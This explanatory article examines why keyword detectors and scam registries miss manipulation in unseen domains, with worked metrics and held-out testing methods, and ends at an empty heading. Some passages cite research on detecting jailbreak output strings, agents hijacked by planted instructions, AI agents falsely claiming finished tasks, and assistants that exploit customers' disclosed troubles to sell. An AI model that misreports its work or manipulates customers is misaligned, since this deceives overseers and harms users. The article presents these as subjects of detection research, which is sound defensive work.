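# Why keyword and scam-registry detectors miss manipulation in unseen domains

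## What keyword and registry detectors do, and what counts as an unseen domain

Keyword detectors and scam registries are two simple tools for finding manipulative messages automatically. A keyword detector flags a text that contains listed words, phrases or patterns. A scam registry is a maintained record of known scams, which software checks for new items such as web addresses, phone numbers and company names. A registry used to block items is called a blocklist. Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting or bypassing a person's judgement instead of informing it, and a scam is manipulation for illicit gain. Both tools can do well on the scams that supplied their entries but still miss almost all manipulation that concerns another part of life.

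Suppose a messaging service compiles a list of phrases from investment scams, such as "guaranteed returns", "wallet" and "act now", and the list catches a good many investment scams. Then a man writes to his niece, whose mother died last week: "You can't face the landlord in this state. Sign the form giving up the flat tonight and I'll take it all off your shoulders." His message matches nothing on the list. A scam registry misses it too, because the uncle has no website and no regulator has issued a warning about him. If there is no real deadline, "tonight" pressures the niece in the same way that "act now" pressures an investor.

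### From exact lookup to a learned list

The simplest detector is an exact lookup, which takes an identifier, such as a web address, and returns "listed" or "not listed". Google Safe Browsing, which warns users of Chrome, Safari and Firefox about dangerous sites, can run this way. In Google's *Local List Mode*, the browser stores a list of shortened hashes. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a string, and changing one character of the string gives an unrelated fingerprint. The browser hashes parts of the address the user wants to visit, compares the results with the stored list, and contacts Google's server only if something matches. Most checks therefore finish on the device, so they are fast and use few resources. However, a local list protects only against threats known at its last update, according to Google's *How To Guides*, and Google offers real-time modes to narrow that gap.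 Lookups of this general kind are widely available. According to *ReDence* (2026), a study of scam-website detection, browsers that come with Safe Browsing or Microsoft's SmartScreen account for 93.3% of browser usage.

Google maintains its own lists, and so do public bodies. In March 2025 IOSCO (2025), the international organisation of securities regulators, opened I-SCAN, a portal where investors, banks and online platforms can check whether a regulator has raised an alert about a company. IOSCO expected it to bring together alerts from over 150 regulators. Entries are short. The one for Koinsglobal, in IOSCO's *International Securities & Commodities Alerts Network (I-SCAN)* (2026), gives the firm's name and web address, the regulator (British Columbia's), a category for unregistered or unlicensed sellers of financial products, and the dates. A match carries weight because a regulator issued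 the alert, but the absence of a match means much less. Regulators contribute voluntarily and the portal does not hold all their warnings, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) pointed out at the launch. The portal also covers only investment alerts, so it would not list the uncle.

Commercial feeds are larger and faster. In *Ctrl+Alt+Deceive*, Kotzias, Pachilakis and colleagues collected 607,000 scam web addresses from two of them and compared the listing dates with browsing records from millions of devices. For recently registered sites that users visited before the feeds listed them, the median delay from first visit to listing was one day. But financial, cryptocurrency and funds-recovery sites drew visits for a median of only one day, so their listings may well appear just as the visits are ending. The study could measure delay only for sites that a feed eventually listed.

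A keyword list checks text rather than an identifier, and it usually contains patterns as well as plain words. The phrase file of SpamAssassin, an open-source email filter, has patterns for "100% guaranteed", "strong buy" and "investment advice". Another pattern matches when "urgent" appears within sixteen characters of a word like "assistance" or "reply". The pattern for "Act Now" requires both capitals, so it misses "act now". Past false alarms seem to have shaped much of the file. A rule about body enhancement excludes "breast cancer", and a developer notes beside a rule about dieting that a small change vastly reduced false positives. Such repairs are why a well-maintained list can flag little ordinary mail. The file covers subjects from spam that its maintainers had seen, including shares, bad credit, refinancing, diets and replica watches. No pattern in it concerns bereavement or giving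 up a tenancy.

People who test language models use keyword lists too. *garak* (2024), a toolkit that probes models for security failures, searches their output for strings like "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken" as signs that an attack worked. Its developers warn that each detector of this type finds one known issue and does not generalise to unseen ones. They also supply trained classifiers.

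A keyword filter can give each rule a weight and combine the weights into a score. SpamAssassin tests an email against all its rules and adds up the points, which can be negative, of those that apply, as SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains. If the total reaches the threshold, the email counts as spam. The default threshold is 5.0, which SpamAssassin's documentation calls quite aggressive, advising internet providers to set 8.0 or 10.0 instead. The filter also lists the matching rules in the email's header, so an administrator can see why a message was flagged and dispute the decision. SpamAssassin is more than a phrase list, since it can also consult blocklists and a trained word-statistics component. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more spam through. jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, which plots error rates for the old version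 3.2.0, recommends a value at which false alarms are much rarer than missed spam, because most people mind losing a real email far more than having to delete spam.

All these lists need someone to notice a scam and write an entry. *LOKI* (2025), a system for discovering scam websites, abandons what its developers call reactive and manually crafted keyword lists, and trains a model on search results to score which queries are worth issuing. A TF-IDF classifier makes a similar move for ordinary text. It learns its list from labelled examples. In the basic version the value of a word *w* in a text is

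count of *w* in the text × log(*N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of training texts and *n* the number that contain *w*. If "the" occurs in every training text, the logarithm is zero and the word drops out. If "wallet" occurs in 100 texts of 10,000, each use counts for log 100, about 4.6 with natural logarithms. A second step, often logistic regression, then learns from the labels how strongly each word should push the verdict up or down, multiplies, sums, and puts out a probability. Whoever labels the examples has become the maintainer of the list. The classifier is still cheap, and it can still explain a flag by naming the words that contributed most.

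Such a model can learn phrases that could appear in a conversation about any subject. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied customer-service assistants that use a customer's disclosed troubles to sell something, and the most predictive phrases in their data included "since you", "given your" and "you mentioned". But words that were not in the classifier's training data have no weight, so they contribute nothing, just like words missing from a handwritten list.

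### Two meanings of "domain", and four ways to be new

Here, a domain is a subject area in which manipulation occurs, and an unseen domain is one that supplied nothing to a detector's list, registry or training data. Housing is unseen for the investment list above but might be well covered for another detector. Jiang and colleagues use "domain" in this sense for the twelve areas their scenarios cover, which include health, finance, insurance, housing and travel. Security researchers generally use the word for an internet domain name, and the 607,000 "scam domains" of Kotzias and colleagues are web addresses.

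It can be hard to tell whether a domain is unseen, because registries often label the subjects of their entries poorly. Kotzias and colleagues could assign one of seven scam types to only 54.5% of their addresses. In one feed, the most common industry tag they examined, for essay and thesis writers, covered 323,060 addresses and had a measured precision of 0%.

An item can be new to a detector in its subject, tactic, wording or web address. A tactic is the way a manipulation works on its target, whatever the subject, such as creating false urgency or exploiting a fear that someone has disclosed. The uncle's message has a new subject and new wording, but it has no web address and its tactic is old.

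A scam's subject is only loosely associated with its tactic. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) collected 102,054 public reports to a scam tracker, sorted a large part of them into 18 scenarios, and used a trained classifier to mark nine "psychological techniques" such as authority, urgency and social proof. (They reserve the word "tactic" for groups of scenarios.) Fake government demands and fake legal threats are different scenarios, but authority and fear each appear in over 70% of both. Across the whole set, the association between scenario and technique has a Cramér's V of 0.195, where 0 is no association and 1 is a complete one. Knowing the subject therefore helps only a little in predicting the tactic, and a scam on a new subject may well use a familiar one. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) bases its labels on this idea, sorting scam videos into six mechanisms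 that each connect a promised benefit to what the viewer must do, so videos about different assets or brands can share a category.

Wording varies even among scams on the same subject. Ma and colleagues used software to cluster their reports into 99 topics, then merged these by hand into the 18 scenarios because many differed only in vocabulary or reporting style. This evidence is indirect, since the reports are victims' accounts and not the scammers' own messages, but it suggests that a keyword list would need many phrasings to cover a single scam.

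Web addresses are the easiest thing for a scammer to replace, but when scammers reuse them, a registry can link scams on different subjects, which a word list cannot. Ma and colleagues linked reports that shared a web address, IP address, email address or phone number, and the largest linked group held 3,809 reports from all 18 scenarios. A phone number listed after a fake job offer could therefore expose a fake charity. The group may be too large, because unrelated shops can share a hosting company's IP address, and some links in another of their groups do run through shared Shopify addresses. Still, because a registry lookup ignores the text, it can catch a scam on a new subject if the identifier is already listed.

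### Where persuasion ends

A manipulation detector also needs to recognize legitimate persuasion, since salespeople, doctors and relatives regularly press their views on others, often rightly. The usual distinction is between giving people reasons and bypassing their ability to weigh reasons, and Jiang and colleagues draw on earlier conceptual work that defines manipulation as bypassing a person's rational agency. For labelling, they count an assistant's reply as exploiting a customer if at least one sentence uses the customer's disclosed situation as a reason or a pressure to take the promoted option, decide at once, or stop asking other people. Sympathy and explanations of costs don't count.

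People disagree even when they apply that rule. Two annotators labelled 300 replies. Their agreement on whether a reply pushed an option at all was 0.90 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Their agreement on whether it exploited the customer's situation was 0.69. The two language models that labelled the full dataset showed the same gap on a similar measure, with 0.85 on the first question and 0.60 on the second. Some of the disagreement must come from the concept itself. A reminder that rent falls due until a tenancy ends is useful information for the niece. The same reminder is harder to classify when it comes late at night, with a form attached, from someone who wants the flat. Whether the urgency is false depends on the landlord's actual deadline, which isn't in any list of words. This disagreement affects every figure for a detector's success,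 because someone first had to decide which messages were manipulative.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Take 1,000 messages, of which 100 are manipulative, and a list that flags 78.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Suppose a detector flags 60 of 100 manipulative items and 18 of 900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of manipulative items it flags, is 60%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are manipulative, is 60 of 78, or 77%. *ScamFerret* (2025), a scam-website detector built on language models, reports recall and precision computed this way.

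Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose recall stays at 60% and the false-positive rate at 2%, but one message in a hundred is manipulative instead of one in ten. Out of 10,000 messages, the list then flags 60 manipulative and 198 harmless ones, and precision drops to 23%. Plain accuracy is a poor guide for a related reason. If the list in the table caught only 2 of the 100 manipulative messages instead of 60, it would still classify 884 of the 1,000 messages correctly.

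These measures all assume a fixed threshold. For detectors that produce a score, researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a random manipulative item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose two manipulative messages score 5.2 and 1.0, and two harmless ones score 3.1 and 1.0. Of the four possible pairs, the manipulative message scores higher in two, lower in one and the same in one, so AUROC is 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A yes-or-no list also has an AUROC, which depends only on its recall and false-positive rate. If nothing on the list matches any message, every pair is a tie and AUROC is exactly 0.5.

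## How a fixed list loses recall and ranking on new material

A keyword list usually still matches a few messages on a new subject. Anyone can calculate the best result the list could give on that subject from the share of manipulative messages it matches and the share of harmless messages it matches.

### The ceiling on recall

A keyword detector can flag a message only if the message contains a listed item. Let *r* be the share of manipulative messages in a domain that contain at least one listed item. Recall in that domain cannot exceed *r*. It equals *r* if one match is enough for a flag and is lower if the detector requires several matches or a minimum score. The same holds for a registry, with *r* as the share of manipulative messages that carry a listed web address, phone number or company name. Raising *r* requires new entries, since *r* doesn't depend on the detector's weights or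 threshold.

Suppose 90% of investment scams contain a phrase from the messaging service's investment list, but only 8% of manipulative messages about housing do. (These shares, like the other values of *r* and *f* below, are illustrative.) Recall on housing is then at most 8%, and the uncle's message to his niece is among the 92% that the list misses. The service might not notice, because if 95 of every 100 manipulative messages it carries are about investments and 5 are about housing, the list can still reach an overall recall of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.08, or about 86%.

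A list may cover less of its own subject than its maintainers think. In *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context*, de Kock (2024) gathered five existing word lists for the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-women online communities. Counting only words that occurred in the study's data, the lists had 586 entries in total and 483 distinct words. The longest list had 194 words, about 40% of the distinct words. That list may well match more than 40% of the relevant messages, since its compilers probably noticed the common words first. But de Kock describes low recall as a known problem with such lists, and adds that people seldom update them because compiling them by hand takes a lot of work. One study of pro-ISIS language relied on a list that was seven years old.

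### Ranking with a yes-or-no list

Let *f* be the share of harmless messages that contain a listed item, which is the false-positive rate if one match is enough to flag a message. The AUROC of a yes-or-no list can be calculated from *r* and *f*. Comparing a random manipulative message with a random harmless one has four possible outcomes.

| Manipulative message | Harmless message | Chance | Credit | Contribution to AUROC |
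|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | No match | *r*(1 − *f*) | 1 | *r*(1 − *f*) |
| Match | Match | *rf* | ½ | *rf*/2 |
| No match | No match | (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*) | ½ | (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)/2 |
| No match | Match | (1 − *r*)*f* | 0 | 0 |

When the last column is added up, the products *rf* cancel and leave

AUROC = (1 + *r* − *f*)/2.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the same result for any yes-or-no predictor and writes it as the average of sensitivity (recall) and specificity (1 − *f*).

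The next table applies the formula to the investment list in three domains. The list's entries came from the investment domain, and housing and banking are unseen.

| Domain (illustrative) | *r* | *f* | Pairs ranked correctly | Tied | Ranked wrongly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.90 | 0.04 | 86.4% | 13.2% | 0.4% | 0.93 |
| Housing | 0.08 | 0.06 | 7.5% | 87.0% | 5.5% | 0.51 |
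| Banking | 0.08 | 0.15 | 6.8% | 79.4% | 13.8% | 0.465 |

On housing, 87% of the pairs are ties, nearly always because neither message contains a listed item. Ties get half-credit, so they account for most of the 0.51.

On banking, *r* is still 8%, but the list does worse than guessing because the harmless mail is different. Banks mention digital wallets in their own notices and tell customers to act now before a card expires, so the list matches harmless messages more often than manipulative ones. AUROC falls below 0.5 whenever *f* is greater than *r*. Reversing the rule, so that messages without a listed item count as suspicious, would raise AUROC to 0.535 but would also flag 85% of the harmless messages.

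The half-credit for ties matters much more here than it does for most detectors. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), a theoretical paper on machine learning, treats it as equivalent to breaking ties at random and notes that people often ignore it because ties are usually rare. Without it, the formula reduces to *r*(1 − *f*), and the housing figure drops from 0.51 to 0.075. Muschelli found that most statistical software counts ties as half, but two Stata commands gave 0.604 and 0.364 for the same data. Anyone who reads that a word list has an AUROC far below 0.5 should check how the software handled ties before concluding that the list ranks manipulative text below benign text.

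### Why weights and thresholds don't help

Better weights for the phrases on a list can do very little to improve its results on housing.

Let *z*₊ be the share of manipulative messages that score zero and *z*₋ the share of harmless messages that do. Assume for now that no rule subtracts points. At best, every manipulative message with any points outranks every harmless message, which contributes 1 − *z*₊ to AUROC. A manipulative message at zero ties with each harmless message at zero, which contributes *z*₊*z*₋/2, and ranks below every harmless message that has points. So

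AUROC ≤ (1 − *z*₊) + *z*₊*z*₋/2.

On housing, *z*₊ is 0.92 and *z*₋ is 0.94, so the limit is 0.08 + 0.432 = 0.512. The plain yes-or-no list already had 0.51, so perfect weights would add only about 0.002. Weights can change the order of two messages only when both contain a listed item, which happens in fewer than one in 200 housing pairs. On banking the limit is 0.471, so the list would stay below chance even with perfect weights.

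The limit is higher if some rules subtract points, as some of SpamAssassin's do. A harmless message can then score below zero and rank beneath a manipulative message at zero. In the best case, only pairs tied at zero lose credit, and the limit becomes 1 − *z*₊*z*₋/2, or 0.568 on housing. Reaching that limit would require rules that recognise harmless housing messages, but a maintainer who compiled the list from investment scams has no examples of such messages to base the rules on.

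Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. A detector gives messages with equal scores the same verdict, so any threshold above zero misses all the manipulative messages that score zero, while a threshold of zero flags every message, harmless or not. Lowering the threshold from 5 points to 1 may gain a little recall from messages with weak matches, but on housing the gains stop at 8%.

The service can land in between only by flagging some of the zero-scoring messages at random. To reach 50% recall on housing, it would have to pick about 46% of them, and it would also flag 49% of harmless messages. The ROC curve, from which AUROC takes its name, plots recall against the false-positive rate. Software usually draws the curve for a yes-or-no predictor as straight lines through a single point. Muschelli warns that these lines give the false impression that the predictor can achieve the rates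 along them, when it has only one real operating point apart from flagging everything or nothing.

A check by Jiang and colleagues shows how identical inputs affect a real classifier. They trained a TF-IDF classifier to spot exploitative replies from the customer's message alone. Because they had balanced their data so that exploitative and other pushy replies were equally common for each kind of message, the message carried no information about the label. The classifier's AUROC was 50.0% for all five families of language models in the study, with no variation between test runs, and more training data of the same kind would not have changed that.

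### Unfamiliar words in a trained classifier

A TF-IDF classifier fails on new material in a slightly different way, because it ignores words that were absent from its training texts. *Feature extraction*, part of the documentation for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives an example in which four short training sentences contain nine different words, so the software represents any text as nine numbers. The sentence "Something completely new." contains none of those words, so it becomes nine zeros. The classifier gives every such text the same baseline probability.

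Such complete blanks are rare in practice, since most English messages contain words like "you" and "the". Suppose the classifier was trained only on texts about investments and is then given the uncle's message. It drops "landlord", "flat" and "shoulders" but may keep "you", "can", "sign", "form" and "take". If investment scammers often asked people to sign a form, the message might get a high score, but so would a letting agent's honest request to sign the same form. The classifier now produces few exact ties, and the limits in the previous section no longer apply in the same way. But it ranks messages by the familiar words that remain, which may have little to do with manipulation in the new domain.

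A scaling step can make this worse. In its standard settings, scikit-learn rescales the values of each text so that their squares add up to 1, which keeps long texts from getting larger values than short ones. Suppose a training text contains nine known words of equal value. After rescaling, each has a value of one third. If "wallet" is the only known word in a housing message, its value is 1, so it pushes the verdict three times as hard as it would in the training text, whatever else the message talks about. The documentation's own numbers include an extreme case. One term occurs in all six example texts, so its presence can't distinguish any of them. In the three texts that contain no other term, it still gets a value of 1. (The basic formula would give such a term zero, but the library adds 1 to the logarithm so that it keeps some value.)

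The classifier also applies its old weights to words whose meaning differs in the new domain. In investment scams, a "deposit" is typically money the scammer wants the victim to pay in, so the classifier may learn to treat the word as a warning sign. In housing, honest landlords and letting agents constantly use it for the money they hold against damage. If the word adds 1.5 to a logistic regression's sum, it multiplies the estimated odds of manipulation by about 4.5, whether a scammer or a letting agent wrote it. Familiar words used in new ways therefore raise the false-positive rate, whereas unknown words mainly lower recall.

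Counting single words discards their order, but a classifier can recover a little of the context by also counting two-word phrases. In one of scikit-learn's examples, the phrase "is this" identifies the only question among four sentences. "Tenancy deposit" would be a similarly useful phrase, but it gets a weight only if it occurred in the training texts, and texts about investments are unlikely to contain it.

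Groups can also change a word's meaning on purpose. de Kock describes ordinary words that acquire a special meaning inside a group, which outsiders find difficult to spot, and notes that in-group language can hide a discussion from moderators. A list that includes such a word will mostly flag people who use it in its ordinary sense, but a list that omits it will miss the group's use. The same study gives some reason to think that words already on a list can stay useful, because over nine months of Reddit posts, the in-group terms changed less in usage than general words of similar frequency did. In those communities, a list might become outdated mostly because members coin new terms. It is unclear whether scammers' vocabulary behaves the same way.

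### Estimating what a list doesn't yet contain

A maintainer with a collection of past reports can estimate how likely the next report is to concern a scam that isn't on the list. The method, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only a count of the scams that appear exactly once in the collection.

Suppose a consumer hotline has received 1,000 reports and has listed every scam in them. In 120 of the reports, the caller describes a scam that no other caller mentioned. The Good-Turing estimate is 120/1,000, so about 12% of the next reports to the hotline will concern an unlisted scam. (These counts are illustrative too.)

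One can see the reasoning by removing each report in turn and checking whether its scam appears in the other 999. For 120 of the reports, it doesn't. A list compiled from 999 reports would therefore miss the scam in the remaining one 12% of the time, and a list compiled from all 1,000 should do about as well on the next report. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) describes the same problem as drawing coloured balls from an urn with replacement and estimating the chance that the next ball has a new colour. It cites a proof that the estimate is correct on average for a sample with one item removed. For the full sample, the estimate's average error is at most 2/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of items, or 0.2 percentage points for the hotline.

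Random error matters more than this small bias. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's worst-case expected squared error is between 0.608/*n* and 0.618/*n*. The typical error is therefore up to about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 reports and up to about 8 with 100.

With very small samples, a single report can change an estimate considerably. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) describe 15 answers that a language model gave to the same question. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred only once, so the estimate was 3/15, or 20%. That was close to the true value, which the researchers had set at 21%, but one more or one fewer meaning that occurred once would have moved the estimate by almost 7 points. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves such unreliable estimates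 towards 50%.

The hotline's figure also applies only if it lists a scam after one report. Many maintainers would rather wait for a second report so that one angry customer can't get an honest company listed. By the general formula, the chance that the next report concerns a scam seen exactly once is twice the number of scams seen exactly twice, divided by *n*. If 50 scams appear twice, this is 2 × 50/1,000, or 10%. A hotline that waits for a second report should expect about 22% of its next reports to concern unlisted scams.

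Both figures depend on what counts as the same scam. If the categories were as broad as Ma and colleagues' 18 scenarios, hardly any would occur just once, so the estimate would be close to zero, even though the next scammer might use wording that no keyword list contains. For a keyword list, the sensible unit is the phrase that an entry would match. The method also assumes that reports arrive independently and that the mix of scams stays the same, and a burst of complaints about one campaign violates both assumptions.

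The 12% estimate applies only to the hotline's own source of reports. The number of one-off scams in those reports would be the same whether manipulators in housing reuse all the listed phrases or none. The unlisted share in housing could therefore be 5% or 100%, and the 12% is not evidence for either. Collecting more hotline reports would make the 12% more precise, but it still wouldn't help estimate the share in housing.

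Raghunathan, Valiant and Zou (2017) note in *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* that earlier research on predicting new discoveries had concentrated on cases where old and new samples come from a single distribution. Their example is Alexander Corbet, a naturalist who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and caught only one specimen of each of 118 species. Counts like this let statisticians predict how many new species he would find if he went back to Malaya. Raghunathan and colleagues developed an estimator for several populations that uses samples from each. If the populations share no species, the expected number of discoveries is the sum of the separate estimates, and the Malayan counts don't help predict discoveries anywhere else.

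The error can go in either direction. One of their small examples has five draws from one population, A, B, C, E and F, and seven from another, A, B, D, E, E, F and F. Each letter in the first sample occurs once, so the Good-Turing estimate gives a probability of 1 that the next draw will be new. Yet six of the seven draws from the second population are letters already seen in the first sample. Samples this small are weak evidence, but a maintainer could make the same mistake with a thousand reports. Someone has to collect housing messages to learn how much of housing a list covers.

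### When a list does transfer

A list works in a new domain if manipulators there use the listed wording and honest writers mostly don't, so that *r* stays well above *f*. Suppose that 30% of investment scams contain a pressure phrase such as "act now", which would fit almost any subject. If manipulative messages about housing contain those phrases just as often, *r* on housing is at least 0.30 instead of 0.08. With *f* still at 0.06, AUROC is at least 0.62, a modest result but better than 0.51. Product names and investment jargon would contribute nothing to this improvement. On banking, the same phrases might raise *f* more than *r*, because honest banks use them too.

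This account fits the results of *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which covers a related problem, detecting AI agents that claim to have completed a task when they have not. A logistic regression detector had an average AUROC of 0.904 on agents built on models that were absent from its training data, but only 0.69 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. The researchers attribute the loss to vocabulary specific to each domain, including the names of things and the formats of the agents' software tools. Much of that vocabulary presumably stays the same when only the model changes. Fine-tuning a small language model instead of using logistic regression did not help, with an AUROC of 0.66 between the domains. Still, 0.69 is well above chance, so some of the wording must have carried over.

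Changing the domain did much less damage in the study of customer-service assistants. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned language models to recognise exploitative replies, and AUROC was still 88.4% when they left one of the 12 domains out of training. AUROC fell by 6.2 percentage points when customers disclosed their troubles in unfamiliar phrasings. These detectors are not word lists and may have learned something more general than wording. But the customers in the study used the same stock sentences in every domain, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now," so leaving out housing, for example, still left those sentences in the training data from the other 11 domains.

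## Testing a detector on domains it has not seen

Most maintainers don't have labelled messages from an unseen domain, so they usually simulate one by removing a domain from the detector's coverage and then testing the detector on it. Researchers call this a held-out test.

### Running a held-out test

The maintainer first records which domain and which tactic each list entry came from, including entries added by hand. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026), a study of Telegram messages that offer internet infrastructure, tests a keyword dictionary that combines words learned only from training messages with terms the researchers picked themselves. The hand-picked terms can reflect anything the researchers had read, including messages like those in the test.

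The maintainer then picks one domain, say housing, and removes its messages, its registry records and every list entry that came from it. A phrase that housing shares with investment scams can stay if the investment scams alone would have put it on the list. The maintainer then rebuilds the whole detector from the remaining material. A TF-IDF classifier needs this rebuild because the housing texts also affected the values of the words that remain. *LOKI* rebuilds its model five times, each time training it on search queries from four scam categories and testing it on the fifth, so that each category is held out once.

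Testers have to fix the threshold before they look at the test results. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows a strict version of this rule. It reserves 20% of each training domain for choosing between versions of a model, and doesn't use the test domain for training, tuning or selection. A messaging service that tolerates a 2% false-positive rate would pick the threshold that flags 2% of reserved harmless messages from the known domains, then apply it unchanged to housing. If it picked the threshold on the housing messages, it would learn only how the detector performs when labelled housing messages are already available.

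For each held-out domain, the service should report AUROC, along with the recall and false-positive rate measured at the fixed threshold. Each figure needs an interval, since a single domain may supply few messages. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scan Messages in Ghana* (2026) compares three classifiers, all of which caught every scam in the test and reached an AUROC of 1.00. The test set had only 28 scams and 16 legitimate messages. Under the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate uncertainty in a percentage, catching all 28 scams gives a 95% interval for recall of about 88% to 100%. Zero false alarms on the 16 legitimate messages would still be compatible with a false-positive rate of 19%. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) includes an interval with its result. Its system caught 83 of 83 scams, with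 an interval for recall of 95.6% to 100%.

Removing a domain also leaves the detector with less material, which could lower recall by itself. A size-matched control separates this effect from the effect of the missing domain. Suppose a list has 500 phrases from ten domains, 50 of them from housing. The maintainer makes one version without the 50 housing phrases and another without 50 phrases chosen at random from the whole list, then tests both on the same housing messages. If recall is 80% for the full list, 76% after the random cut and 8% after the housing cut, the smaller size explains about 4 points of the loss and the missing domain explains the other 68. Repeating the random cut several times helps, because one draw might happen to remove the most useful phrases. For a trained classifier, the control uses the same number of training texts as the version without housing, but includes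 some from housing.

### Pooled results and rare manipulation

Suppose 85% of the manipulative texts in a test come from listed domains, where recall is 0.90, and 15% come from unseen domains, where it is 0.08. Overall recall is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.08, or about 0.78. A buyer who sees only the overall figure can't tell that the detector misses 92% of the manipulative texts from unseen domains. A developer could also raise that figure just by adding more texts from listed domains, such as investment scams, to the test.

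Breaking the results down by category exposes such gaps. *Scam Shield* (2025) reports recall above 0.97 for finance, pet and loan scams but only 0.77 for lottery scams and 0.73 for romance scams. The researchers suggest that romance scams are harder to detect from keywords because they depend more on emotional manipulation than on explicit talk of money. Few developers publish results by tactic. *SoK*, by Alam, Rahman and colleagues, reviewed 55 studies of phishing-website detectors and found none that reported results for each tactic.

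Pooling distorts AUROC in a different way, because a pooled AUROC also compares messages from different domains. A detector might rank messages perfectly within banking and within housing, but give every banking message a higher score than any housing message. If the domains are equally large and have the same share of manipulation, a quarter of the pairs compare a manipulative housing message with a harmless banking one, and the detector ranks all of those wrongly. Its pooled AUROC is 0.75, although its AUROC is 1 in each domain. Pooling can also inflate AUROC. If nearly all the manipulative messages come from banking and nearly all the harmless ones from housing, a detector that only recognises banking will have a pooled AUROC close to 1.

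Test sets also tend to contain far more manipulation than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of detectors of hijacked AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in something it reads. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

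If 1 text in 200 is manipulative, 20,000 texts contain 100 manipulative ones. In a listed domain with recall *r* = 0.90 and false-positive rate *f* = 0.04, the list flags 90 of them along with 796 harmless texts, so its precision is about 10%. In an unseen domain with *r* = 0.08 and *f* = 0.06, it flags 8 manipulative texts and 1,194 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.7%. Picking texts at random would give a precision of 0.5%. Even in the listed domain, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 4% to about 0.45% for half of the flags to be correct.

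Trained detectors have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, the planting of instructions described above. Its best-ranking detector has a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten is an attack, but 0.070 when one in a thousand is.

### What each kind of split can show

A held-out domain is only one of several ways to divide the data, and each way tests a different kind of newness.

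| Split | What is new in the test | What a good result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual messages | The detector works on more of the same material | Near copies in the training data |
| Domain | The subject | The detector works on another subject | Templates or authors that the domains share |
| Tactic | The way the manipulation works | The detector catches an unfamiliar tactic | Familiar subject words that give the answer away |
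| Source | The dataset or organisation | The detector doesn't depend on one collection's quirks | Which of several differences caused a loss |
| Time | The period | The detector copes with later messages | Subjects that haven't yet appeared |

Random splits are the weakest of these, and near copies can make them almost useless. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) checked a random split of DataPhish 2025, an email collection they had used in earlier work. DataPhish holds four versions of each email, one written by a person and three rewritten by language models. Of 2,300 test emails, 2,211 (96%) had another version of the same email in the training data. Their earlier detector's recall was 99.7% on those emails and 82.1% on the other 89. They now keep all versions of an email, and any near-duplicates, on the same side of the split.

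A source split leaves a whole dataset out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets with 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts. His classifiers use the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when he left out one dataset at a time. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, although the two accuracies for each dataset come from somewhat different samples.

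Eleven of Fomin's datasets each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could often get the right answer by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier named the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts. But this can't fully explain the loss, because there was still a substantial gap on datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt. Removing 14 suspicious features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the loss. He recommends the dataset-guessing classifier as a sanity check, and warns that a source split understates the loss in practice if the datasets were all put together by similar methods.

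The same detector's performance can drop by different amounts depending on the split. *PeerReveal* (2026), a detector of AI-written peer reviews, lost 6 to 9 points on a score that combines precision and recall when its developers left one academic domain out of training. It lost at most about 2 points when they left out one family of AI writers, such as GPT or Gemini. A new domain doesn't always lower performance much. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a model that checks whether web agents follow policies, and leaving out one of five domains reduced its accuracy from about 93% to 90.8%.

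For a tactic split, the maintainer would remove from the training data every message that uses a given tactic, such as false urgency, whatever its subject. This complements a domain split, which usually leaves familiar tactics in the training data. It requires tactic labels, and it may remove a lot of data because one message can use several tactics. If the training and test messages come from the same datasets, they also share those datasets' quirks. Fomin points out this weakness in an earlier detector whose developers held out types of attack.

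Time splits suit registries and lists particularly well, because a maintainer can take the list as it stood on 1 January and test it on messages from February. But if February's scams are still mostly about investments, a good result is little evidence that the list would catch housing scams. Alam and colleagues gave 49% of the studies in their review the lowest mark for coping with change, meaning the developers neither designed their detectors for changing tactics nor tested them on later data.

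### Matched pairs and trivial baselines

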